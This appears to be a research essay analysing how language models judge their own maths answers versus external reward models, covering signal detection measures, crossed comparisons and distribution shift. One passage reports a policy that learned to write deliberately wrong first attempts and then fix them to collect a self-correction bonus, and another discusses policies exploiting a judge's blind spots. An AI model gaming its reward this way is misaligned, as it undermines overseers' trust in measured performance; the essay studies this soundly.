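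The 1.7-point difference in TNR is weak evidence of a real difference between the two judges. The original policy gets about 3,190 of the 5,000 MATH test problems wrong, so the difference between two TNRs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. Averaging over three random seeds reduces the noise from sampling answers, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. A second ORM trained on the same data might easily differ from the first by a point.

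Even if the 1.7-point difference is real, it may not come from capacity. The self-judge samples its verdict, so it sometimes accepts an answer to which it assigns less than a 50% chance of being correct. A fixed 50% cutoff would always reject that answer. If the ORM used a cutoff, some of its advantage comes from decoding, and giving the self-judge a cutoff too would remove that part.

### The missing measurement

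A full comparison of two judges on two policies needs four measurements, and the paper reports three. It does not measure how well the ORM judges the new policy's answers.

Without that number, the split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the ORM would reject 80% of the new policy's wrong answers. Changing the policy first would then lower the rejection rate by 8.4 points (from 88.4% to 80%), and changing the judge would lower it by another 3.6 (to 76.4%). The total drop is the same, but the part attributed to capacity doubles.

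The missing cell also matters because the new policy's mistakes may be harder to spot. There is good evidence that policies differ in how easily their mistakes can be spotted. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers in every combination. In mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, whereas a strong model that makes an early mistake often stays consistent with it for the rest of the solution.

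This can't explain much here if difficulty depends only on how strong the policy is, because the new policy is only 0.9 points more accurate than the original. If fine-tuning had just removed 0.9 points' worth of wrong answers, all of which the self-judge would have caught, TNR would have fallen from 86.7% to 86.5%. For TNR to fall ten points, the new policy's wrong solutions must differ from the old ones in some way that first-attempt accuracy doesn't measure. That is possible, since training on correct solutions could make wrong ones read more like correct ones.

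The ORM's score on the new policy would not settle whether distribution shift caused the self-judge's drop in TNR, because the ORM also learned from the original policy's answers. If the ORM's TNR also fell to about 78%, that would fit equally well with distribution shift and with mistakes that are harder for any judge to detect. If it stayed near 88%, both explanations would be doubtful, and the drop would seem specific to a model judging itself. This could happen if the same misunderstanding led the model to give a wrong answer and then approve it.

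*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models as judges of individual steps in difficult maths solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest true negative rate (TNR) on its own solutions. Some of this difficulty may come from Gemini being a strong policy, rather than from a weakness in self-judging, because all three judges found mistakes by the weakest policy, Claude Sonnet 4, easier to spot than mistakes by the two stronger ones.

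*LaSeR* (2025) trained policies to score their own answers from the last token, then had three existing external reward models score the same answers. The self-judge had a higher F1 than the two external models of about 7 billion parameters and matched the third, which has 72 billion. If self-judging were inherently worse, one would expect the opposite. But the external models hadn't trained on the same examples as the self-judge, so this comparison doesn't fill the missing cell either.

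### How much is a more lenient threshold?

The self-judge's TNR drops by 10.3 points when it switches to judging its own policy's answers, but its true positive rate (TPR) rises by 3.0 points. A lower threshold for accepting answers would also reduce TNR and raise TPR, so some of the drop in TNR could come from leniency rather than worse judgement.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a way to estimate the two separately. It treats a judge as weighing up a single quantity of evidence that an answer is correct, and accepting the answer if the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for correct answers and for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between those averages. With the formulas as given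 in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), and 1 − TNR as the false-alarm rate,

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(1-\text{TNR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{TPR}) + z(1-\text{TNR})\big]$$

where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the ORM, z(0.669) is 0.44 and z(0.116) is −1.20, which gives a d′ of 1.63. A positive c means that the judge is conservative about accepting.

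| Judge and policy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| ORM on original policy | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| Self-judge on original policy | 1.55 | 0.34 |
| Self-judge on new policy | 1.24 | 0.10 |

The self-judge became more lenient on its own policy and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the loss in sensitivity, 0.31 out of 0.39, occurs when the policy changes.

If the self-judge's threshold on the new policy were tightened until its TPR returned to 67.0%, its d′ of 1.24 would give a TNR of 78.9%. By this measure, the more lenient threshold accounts for about 2.5 points of the 10.3-point drop in TNR, and poorer separation for about 7.8. The split depends on what is held fixed. Holding c at 0.34 instead would give a TNR of 83.1% and attribute 6.7 points to the threshold, but TPR would drop to 61%. Matching TPR is more useful to a developer, who wants to know how many mistakes a judge catches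 when it rejects a given share of correct answers.

These estimates rest on strong assumptions about the evidence, because a single pair of rates can't reveal its distribution. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed for both correct and wrong answers, with equal spread. Equal spread is doubtful for language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials of factual questions with three models, using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the evidence. The spread for wrong answers was between 0.52 and 0.84 times the spread for correct ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an estimate of this ratio at ordinary sampling temperature was 0.63. The ratio could be different for these judges, because they give a verdict on an answer, which is not the same as the answer's probability.

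One can redo the calculation with a ratio s other than 1. The standard generalisation of d′ is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\big[z(\text{TPR}) - s\,z(1-\text{TNR})\big]$$

With s at 0.6, the three sensitivities become 1.40, 1.34 and 1.16. Their order is unchanged and the policy step is still the larger one, but the drop is smaller, and the share due to the threshold at matched TPR grows from 2.5 points to about 4. The loss of sensitivity between the two policies would disappear only if s were about 0.2, far below anything Cacioli measured. The calculation assumes that s is the same for both policies, which nobody has checked.

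A judge that outputs probabilities makes most of this unnecessary, because AUROC needs no threshold. *PROVE* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, measured AUROC for models judging their own answers and other models' answers. Every model scored lowest on its own answers, where GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 and the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models each reached about 0.64 or 0.65. So at least in that setting, leniency alone doesn't explain why models judge their own answers less accurately. The pooled gap, 0.726 for self-judging against 0.821 for judging across models, probably overstates the effect of self-judging, because GPT-5.4 did the cross-model judging and the self-judging figure includes the weaker judges.

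### Which training mix?

The 12-point gap has another problem, which comes from the proportions of right and wrong examples in the training data. Xiong and colleagues tried three mixes, each with 125,000 conversations that begin with a wrong answer. The number that begin with a correct answer was 60,000, 125,000 or 180,000. They trained each mix with and without another 60,000 correct-to-correct conversations. These are the self-judge's results on its own answers, with d′ added under the equal-spread assumption:

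| Training mix | Correct-to-correct examples | TPR | TNR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More wrong | No | 63.6% | 82.4% | 1.28 |
| More wrong | Yes | 61.5% | 84.3% | 1.30 |
| Balanced | No | 72.1% | 75.3% | 1.27 |
| Balanced | Yes | 70.0% | 76.4% | 1.24 |
| More correct | No | 72.6% | 75.1% | 1.28 |
| More correct | Yes | 72.1% | 76.2% | 1.30 |

The choice of mix moves TNR by as much as nine points but hardly touches d′. In other words, it mostly sets the threshold.

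This is expected, because a judge learns how common correct answers are in its training data as well as what they look like. By Bayes' rule, cutting the correct examples from 125,000 to 60,000 should lower a well-calibrated judge's log-odds of "Yes" by ln(125/60), or about 0.73. An answer that had a 60% chance of "Yes" would drop to 42%. The same rule predicts a clear rise with 180,000 correct examples, but the rise barely appears, so the share of correct examples explains only part of the result. The Qwen model also suggests this, since it learned from a roughly balanced set and became far more lenient than the Llama models.

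It is unclear which mix the headline comparison used. The caption of the paper's table of mixes describes the starred models as the ones trained with more wrong answers, and adds that the external ORM used the same dataset. In the table itself, the star is on the balanced row. The self-judge's headline figures of 70.0% and 76.4% match the balanced mix with correct-to-correct examples. The text adds to the confusion by assigning 63.6% and 82.4% to the mix with more correct answers, although the table gives them to the mix with more wrong ones, and only the table's version fits the authors' own explanation. (The paper also gives two different names for the base model in this experiment. The first-attempt accuracy of 36.2% matches Llama-3-SFT.)

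If the caption is right, the ORM trained mostly on wrong answers, while the self-judge in the headline row trained on a balanced set. This difference in training data would make the ORM stricter, regardless of whether the judge is assessing its own answers. The comparable self-judge would be the one with a TPR of 61.5% and a TNR of 84.3%, which reduces the TNR gap from 12.0 points to 4.1. If the starred middle row also uses the mostly wrong training mix, 1.7 of those 4.1 points correspond to the change of judge and 2.4 to the change of policy.

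The self-judge is no more accurate on this reading, because its TPR is now 5.4 points lower than the ORM's. Its balanced accuracy is 72.9%, compared with 73.2% for the headline version and 77.7% for the ORM. On either reading, the self-judge's balanced accuracy is 4.5 to 4.8 points lower than the ORM's, and its d′ is 0.33 to 0.39 lower. There is much weaker evidence that the self-judge specifically misses wrong answers than that it is less accurate overall.

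### What further training did to the verdicts

After supervised fine-tuning, Xiong and colleagues trained the Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) in some runs and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in others. The main reward did not score the verdicts themselves. Each cell below gives TPR, then TNR. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems, and Minerva Math covers university-level science and maths.

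| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 93.0 / 47.7 | 89.6 / 45.9 | 91.7 / 36.1 |
| PPO, 100 steps | 97.5 / 56.4 | 98.1 / 33.5 | 87.4 / 29.7 |
| PPO, 220 steps (final) | 98.6 / 47.6 | 97.8 / 39.3 | 94.2 / 32.4 |
| DPO, round 2 | 91.3 / 56.2 | 81.9 / 51.8 | 86.7 / 36.2 |
| DPO, round 5 (final) | 92.0 / 50.6 | 88.2 / 44.5 | 92.4 / 37.4 |

The final PPO model improved on MATH500, where it accepts more correct answers and rejects as many wrong ones as before. On the other two benchmarks, it accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. By its last round, DPO had changed most of the figures by only one to three points. The authors conclude that reinforcement learning does not consistently make the verdicts more accurate, and that PPO mainly produces different trade-offs between accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. They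 suggest that the final PPO model leans towards accepting because it is easier to keep a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

The MATH500 columns are also noisy. The final PPO model gets about 121 of the 500 problems wrong on its first attempt, so the 95% Wilson interval for its TNR runs from 39% to 56%. The apparent peak at step 100 lies at the edge of that range. The figures also exclude the cases, under 10% of the total, in which the Qwen model gave no readable verdict.

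One attempt to reward self-correction directly failed. The team gave a reward of 1.5 for a wrong first attempt followed by a correct final answer, and 1 for any other correct final answer. After 150 steps of PPO, the model got 18.6% of MATH500 right on its first attempt and 77.6% right at the end. It had learned to write wrong answers on purpose and then fix them. A TNR measured on that policy could be very high, since planted mistakes are easy for a judge to detect.

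With Llama-3-8B-it, the team also added preference pairs that ranked the right verdict above the wrong one. On MATH, the best-tuned combination raised TNR from 76.1% to 81.4% but lowered TPR from 63.6% to 61.6%. On GSM8K, the full set of preference pairs lowered both TNR, from 79.3% to 76.7%, and TPR, from 74.0% to 67.1%.

The authors suspect that DPO optimises something different from what determines the judge's verdicts in use. DPO's implicit reward depends on how the probability of a verdict compares with its probability under the reference model, whereas a sampled verdict depends on the probability itself. If training cuts the probability of "Yes" on a wrong answer from 90% to 70%, the implicit reward has moved in the right direction, but the judge will still usually accept the answer. They propose trying a method that optimises the probability directly.

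The largest change in any of these experiments came when the stronger Llama-3.1-70B, rather than Llama-3-8B-it itself, wrote the revisions in the smaller model's training data. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 22.6% to 28.3%. The self-judge's TPR fell from 63.6% to 36.7%, so it rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct answers, while its TNR was almost unchanged at 76.7%.

Xiong and colleagues again attribute this to distribution shift: the small model had adopted its teacher's way of solving problems, but it had learned to judge solutions written in its own earlier style. This is plausible, and the effect is larger than in the main comparison. But the drop here is in TPR, while in the main comparison it is mainly in TNR, so distribution shift alone doesn't predict which kind of error a judge will make. Distillation also changed the judge and the policy together, since they share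 the same weights. The distilled judge would have to score the older policy's answers to show whether it has trouble only with the new answers or became worse at judging in general.

### Running a complete crossed comparison

The way to avoid these ambiguities is a *crossed comparison*, in which every judge scores the answers of every policy. For the question that Xiong's team posed, the smallest useful version has two policies and four judges:

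| Judge | Answers from original policy | Answers from new policy |
|---|---|---|
| ORM trained on the original policy's answers | 88.4% | not measured |
| Self-judge (the new policy's weights) | 86.7% | 76.4% |
| ORM trained on the new policy's answers | not measured | not measured |
| Outside judge trained on neither | not measured | not measured |

The table lists the true negative rates (TNRs) from the Llama experiment, and a second table should list the true positive rates (TPRs). All the trained judges need the same mix of right and wrong examples, because the mix alone can change these rates a lot.

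1. Freeze both policies and sample several answers from each to the same problems. Mark all the answers with one checker.

2. Restrict the comparison to problems that both policies can contribute to. Zhou and colleagues calculate TNR only on problems that every policy got wrong at least once, and TPR only on those that every policy got right at least once. Otherwise, a stronger policy's wrong answers come from harder problems, and the comparison confuses the problem with the policy.

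3. Have every judge score every answer in a fresh context, without telling it who wrote the answer. Record the probability of "Yes" as well as the verdict, so that it is possible to match thresholds afterwards.

4. Compare the columns for each judge, and then compare those differences across judges.

The last step comes down to one quantity, the interaction:

$$I = \big(\text{TNR}_{\text{self, new}} - \text{TNR}_{\text{self, original}}\big) - \big(\text{TNR}_{\text{ORM, new}} - \text{TNR}_{\text{ORM, original}}\big)$$

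Here "ORM" means the one trained on the original policy's answers. The first bracket is −10.3. If that ORM scores 88% on the new policy's answers, I is about −10, and the drop is specific to self-judging. If it scores 78%, the second bracket is −10.4 and I is close to zero, so the drop is not specific to self-judging. The other two judges' scores then show why both fell. If the ORM trained on the new policy's answers does well on them, the cause was distribution shift, and newer training data can fix it. If that ORM and the outside judge both do badly, the new policy's mistakes are harder to detect.

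It is best to calculate I at matched TPR or from AUROC. Otherwise, a self-judge that has only become more lenient towards its own answers will seem to have become worse at judging them.

With more models, a regression can replace the subtraction. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models judge every wrong answer that any of the six had given to 4,646 questions about medical images, a total of 122,364 verdicts. Their model of the chance of accepting a wrong answer is, in simplified form,

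$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha_{\text{judge}} + \beta_{\text{policy}} + \gamma_{\text{dataset}} + \delta_{\text{judge}}\,[\text{judge is the policy}]$$

plus random effects for the question, the individual input and each judge's behaviour on each question. The α terms absorb how lenient each judge is in general, and the β terms absorb how convincing each policy's mistakes are to everyone. What remains, δ, is the extra willingness to accept a mistake that the judge made itself. With two judges and two policies, δ is the interaction from before, on a different scale.

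All six models had a positive δ. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was their own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of comparable mistakes by others would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

Jin and colleagues ran this regression only on wrong answers, so the results can't show whether the judge misses its own mistakes in particular or is too lenient towards everything it writes. Running the same regression on correct answers would distinguish the two. If δ is just as large there, the model overrates its own answers whether or not they are correct, and a stricter threshold for them would help. If δ is near zero for correct answers, the judge is failing to detect its own errors, and moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing another.

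The choice of judges also affects the comparison. Lu and colleagues grouped judges by whether they were the policy itself, another model from the same family or a model from a different family. Among the strongest reasoning models, verifier gain was smallest for self-judging, larger within the family and largest across families. An ORM built from the same base model as the policy may therefore miss some of the same errors as the self-judge. If it is the only external judge, the interaction will come out too small, which is another reason to include a judge from a different family.

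The interaction also needs more data than a single TNR because it combines the errors of four estimates. On the full MATH test set, with about 3,150 wrong answers per policy, its 95% interval would be about ±2.6 points if the four estimates were independent, which is narrow enough to distinguish an interaction of −10 from 0. On a 500-problem subset, the interval would be about ±8 points, too wide to reliably distinguish −5 from 0. When each problem has several answers, resampling whole problems rather than individual answers gives more accurate intervals. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, so each trained judge needs at least two or three runs before a difference of a point or two can be interpreted.

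## Testing whether distribution shift is to blame

Xiong and colleagues attribute 10.3 points of the drop in their self-judge's true negative rate (TNR) to distribution shift. Distribution shift can involve several different changes in the answers. Some need only a correction to the judge's scores, while others need new training data or a better judge. To tell them apart, researchers can freeze one judge and have it score the policy's answers at several points in training.

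### Four kinds of shift

Let x be a question, y an answer and c its correctness. When a judge scores the answers of policy e, its cases follow the distribution

$$p_e(x, y, c) = p_e(x)\;\pi_e(y \mid x)\;p(c \mid x, y)$$

Here p_e(x) is the mix of questions and π_e(y | x) is the way the policy answers them. The remaining factor is the same for every policy, since 11 is the right answer to the O'Hara problem whichever policy gives it. When the inputs change but the rule connecting them to the label does not, statisticians call it *covariate shift*. A judge that applied the rule perfectly would be unaffected, but a real judge relies partly on cues that separated right from wrong answers in its training data, and those cues may fail on other answers.

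Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write Acc_e(J_t) for the accuracy of a judge trained on answers from policy t and tested on answers from policy e. The same subscripts work for the true positive rate (TPR) and TNR. If t and e differ, the judge can meet any of these changes:

| What changes | Likely effect on a frozen judge | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
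| Questions: new topics or harder problems | TPR, TNR and calibration can all move | Labelled answers to the new questions |
| Answer style: right and wrong answers both look different | TPR and TNR move in opposite directions, or both fall | A new threshold if they move in opposite directions; reweighting or retraining if both fall |
| Base rate: more or fewer answers are right, but they look the same as before | TPR and TNR stay put; calibration moves | A correction to the scores |
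| Remaining errors: the policy no longer makes obvious mistakes | TNR falls; TPR stays about the same | Retraining, if the judge can learn to spot the rest; otherwise a better judge |

Zhou and colleagues provide direct evidence that obvious mistakes become less common as policies improve. They counted surface errors in solutions from models of different strengths and found that stronger models made fewer.

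Both policies answered the same MATH problems with almost the same accuracy, so new questions and a new base rate can't explain the drop that Xiong's team measured. The remaining possible explanations are a change of style, a change in the errors that remain, or something specific to a model judging itself.

A base-rate change is the easiest to repair. The correctness of a particular answer is fixed, but a judge that can't work it out has to go by how often similar-looking answers are right. If the base rate moves from b_old to b_new and nothing else changes, the corrected score s′ is

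$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{b_{\text{old}}}{1-b_{\text{old}}}$$

When the base rate rises from 50% to 80%, adjusting for the change raises a score of 0.5 to 0.8. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so AUROC does too.

For a change of style, *importance weighting* can sometimes help without any new labels. It multiplies each old answer's contribution to the training loss by

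$$w(x, y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

so that the answers the new policy is more likely to write count for more. This only works if the old data contain some answers of the new kind. Every language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in theory they always could, but a finite dataset won't include the very improbable ones.

The weights also become extreme. If each token of a 300-token solution is 5% more probable under the new policy, w is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million, and that one example would outweigh the rest. To reduce this effect, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) raises the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 2.3 million into about 1.015. The weights are then nearly equal, so little correction remains.

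Their policies still improved. On a summarisation task judged by a large reward model instead of human raters, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with their method. But the method also resets the model used as the baseline for the drift penalty. In a single-seed comparison, that reset alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three, so most of the gain came from the reset.

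### Scoring checkpoints with a frozen judge

To test whether distribution shift is to blame, researchers can save the policy at several checkpoints, have each checkpoint answer the same problems, and score all the answers with one judge whose weights and threshold never change. The judge shouldn't have trained on those problems.

As a policy improves, a growing share of its wrong answers comes from hard problems. Comparing the true negative rate (TNR) within bands of difficulty removes this effect. The bands should come from the benchmark's own difficulty levels or from another model's success rate. If they come from the same answers that the judge scores, a problem can end up in the "easy" band because the early checkpoint solved it by chance.

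Evaluators should draw the same proportion of right and wrong answers at every checkpoint, so that the base rate stays fixed when they measure accuracy and calibration error. They should also report calibration at the natural base rate.

When a model judges its own answers, training changes both the judge and the answers, so the test has to separate the two. Using weights from early in training to judge answers from late in training isolates the change in the answers. Using the late weights to judge the early answers shows whether training has damaged the model's ability to judge.

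The reward used to train the policy also matters. A reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". If the judge's score is the reward, training favours answers that the judge overrates. Training against an answer key doesn't create this pressure, so running the test on both kinds of policy separates ordinary distribution shift from exploitation of the judge.

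In an invented example, a policy answers 1,000 problems, half easy and half hard, once at an early checkpoint and once at a late one. An ORM trained on the early checkpoint's answers to other problems, then frozen, judges both sets of answers.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy problems (rejected) | 100 (90) | 25 (20) |
| Wrong answers to hard problems (rejected) | 400 (280) | 300 (175) |
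| TNR | 74% | 60% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% |

Accuracy hardly moves, because the late checkpoint has more correct answers and the judge is good at accepting those, but TNR falls by 14 points. If the judge had kept its early rejection rates of 90% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, TNR on the late checkpoint's errors would have been 71.5%. The changed mix of easy and hard problems among the errors therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the drop, and the other 11.5 are not explained by the mix.

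A stable TPR makes a shift in the threshold unlikely, because a shift that lowered the TNR would also have raised the TPR. The next step is to train a second ORM on the late checkpoint's answers. Suppose it has the same TPR and a TNR of 64%. Training on the new data then recovers 4 of the 11.5 points lost, and the other 7.5 come from errors that an ORM of this size misses even after training on similar ones. But with only 325 wrong answers, each late TNR is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so a real test would need several answers per problem to confirm a 4-point recovery.

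### Implicit rewards and unfamiliar wording

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of a policy's own scores with a separate reward model under distribution shift. The policy's score was its implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since preference training began. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same human or GPT-4 preferences, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training sets. They tested each reward model on its own dataset and five others.

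On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one in only 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. For example, when Gemma-2B was trained on a set of human-rated conversations, both models ranked 70.8% of the held-out pairs correctly. On the other datasets, accuracy fell to 64.1% for the explicit model and 59.7% for the implicit one.

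Most of those tests changed the prompts and the responses together. Lin's team also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To shift the responses, they kept the prompts and had versions of Llama 3 write new responses. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better than the implicit one in both tests. Its labels were also better for training. After two further rounds of preference training, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's.

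Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation. An explicit reward model reads its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, h. If h stays fixed, a training step on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the score of some other answer ȳ in proportion to

$$\big\langle\, h(\bar y),\; h(y^+) - h(y^-) \,\big\rangle$$

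Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so their scores rise and fall together. The implicit reward, however, depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for probability.

In a small experiment, models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far below chance. Larger tests with six models gave these average accuracies:

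| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit model does badly when the wording changes, but after training on chat it does better than the explicit model on maths and code. However, when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B models on the same chat dataset, the explicit one scored 83.0% on a benchmark's reasoning problems and the implicit one scored 71.7%. When they used another chat dataset, the implicit model scored higher, 73.6% to 62.0%. So it isn't settled which kind of model handles a change of subject better.

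Razin and colleagues found evidence against a competing explanation, that implicit reward models are worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They tested it with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On unseen networks, the implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it couldn't produce any correct routes.

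These results provide little evidence about a self-judge like the one Xiong's team built. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models that use the probability of "Yes" as the score behaved like explicit reward models. The weakness comes from using an answer's own probability as its reward, so asking the policy for a verdict avoids the problem.

### External judges age too

Separate reward models also lose accuracy under distribution shift. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model for English summaries after translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, and translating only the responses lowered it to 65.7%. Calibration error fell from 14.5% to 10.8% with translated prompts but rose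 to 20.0% with translated responses.

They also varied the size of the shift by replacing, inserting and deleting random words. When responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they were badly garbled, confidence collapsed too and calibration recovered. Random word changes are a crude stand-in for a policy in training, but a policy also shifts gradually, and small shifts were the ones that made the scores misleading. A detector based on unusual scores wasn't a reliable warning either, with an AUROC of 0.73 for translated responses.

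Singh and colleagues studied how well judges evaluate answers from newer models. They trained judges on answers from either older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B or newer, stronger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B, then tested every judge on both kinds. Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge has to pick the right one in both orders, so guessing gives 25%. The older and newer test sets have the same questions and base rate, and there is no acceptance threshold that could shift between them. No judge scored answers from its own base model, so all of them are external.

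These are the results on olympiad-style maths problems that the judges had not trained on. SFT is supervised fine-tuning and DPO is direct preference optimisation.

| Judge | Training | Old judge, old answers | Old judge, new answers | New judge, old answers | New judge, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
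| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Every old judge did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The same three models, before any training as judges, also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points with or without training, so it may have occurred because the newer answers are harder to judge, rather than because the judges were out of date.

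The better evidence for ageing comes from comparing the old and new judges. On average, the new judges were 4.1 points more accurate than the old ones on newer answers but 1.1 points less accurate on older answers. If the newer training data were simply better, the new judges should have been more accurate on both. The advantage of matching training and test answers appears in all nine rows, but the rows are not independent because they share test questions and base models. Each accuracy is also uncertain by about 2 points, since it is based on 2,500 pairs.

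The judges trained only with SFT gained much less from newer data than the other judges did. Llama gained 0.3 points after a drop of 4.2, Ministral gained 2.0 after a drop of 4.0, and Mistral-24B gained 1.1 after a drop of 0.9. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the old judges dropped less, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4.

Singh and colleagues also tried updating the old DPO judges with one more pass over the newer answers. They concluded that this largely removed the benefit of retraining from scratch for two of the three judges, but their accuracy figures don't support that. The updated judges scored 37.2%, 54.8% and 66.1% on newer answers, 3.7 to 4.3 points below the retrained ones. The small differences they plot as the remaining benefit of retraining instead match the updated judges' gains over the old ones.

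New questions lowered scores more than new answers did in this study, the opposite of what LeVine's team found. The Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on newer answers scored 79.1% on fresh answers to its training questions, but 69.7% on questions it hadn't seen. Both sets of questions come from the same source, so a change of topic doesn't explain the gap. The judge may have learned the solutions to its training questions, in which case it could recognise a right answer without checking the reasoning. Testing a judge on the policy's own training problems can therefore make it look much better than it will be in use.

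### A frozen judge that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, using a frozen external judge's score as the reward. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added layer that outputs a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, here "correct" and "incorrect". They compared this with a run that used a judge with the same base model and prompt, but whose score came directly from the probabilities of the option letters.

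Before training began, they calibrated both judges by *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that the corrected score is

$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

where p is the judge's raw probability and σ is the sigmoid function. They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. Neither judge had seen answers from the policy, and neither changed during the run.

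Over the 25,600 answers in each run, the judge with the added layer had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the other judge. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the score should have risen faster than accuracy. The policy improved on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached with the answer key as the reward. A run with random rewards reached 72.8%.

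The difference between 0.074 and 0.141 shows that one way of reading a score was better than the other. It doesn't measure ageing, because both judges were frozen and the weaker one's gap was also fairly steady, between 0.09 and 0.13. The evidence against ageing is the flat gap, which comes from one run of 100 steps on one subject, with a judge about 16 times larger than the policy. A longer run might move the policy further from familiar answers.

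The judge became poorly calibrated when training used only the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the correct answers and rejected about 90% of the wrong ones. This true negative rate stayed steady throughout training, so the judge wasn't becoming more lenient.

The judge's miscalibration looks at least partly like a base-rate shift. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. The judge's scores were slightly too low on the full training set, where the policy is correct much more often, and too high on the hard problems, where it is correct less often. By the base-rate formula, a score of 0.5 should have dropped to about 0.27 on the hard problems. AUROC also fell, from 0.956 to 0.89, but it was pooled across problems, so removing the easy ones would lower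 it even if the judge were just as good at comparing answers to the same problem.

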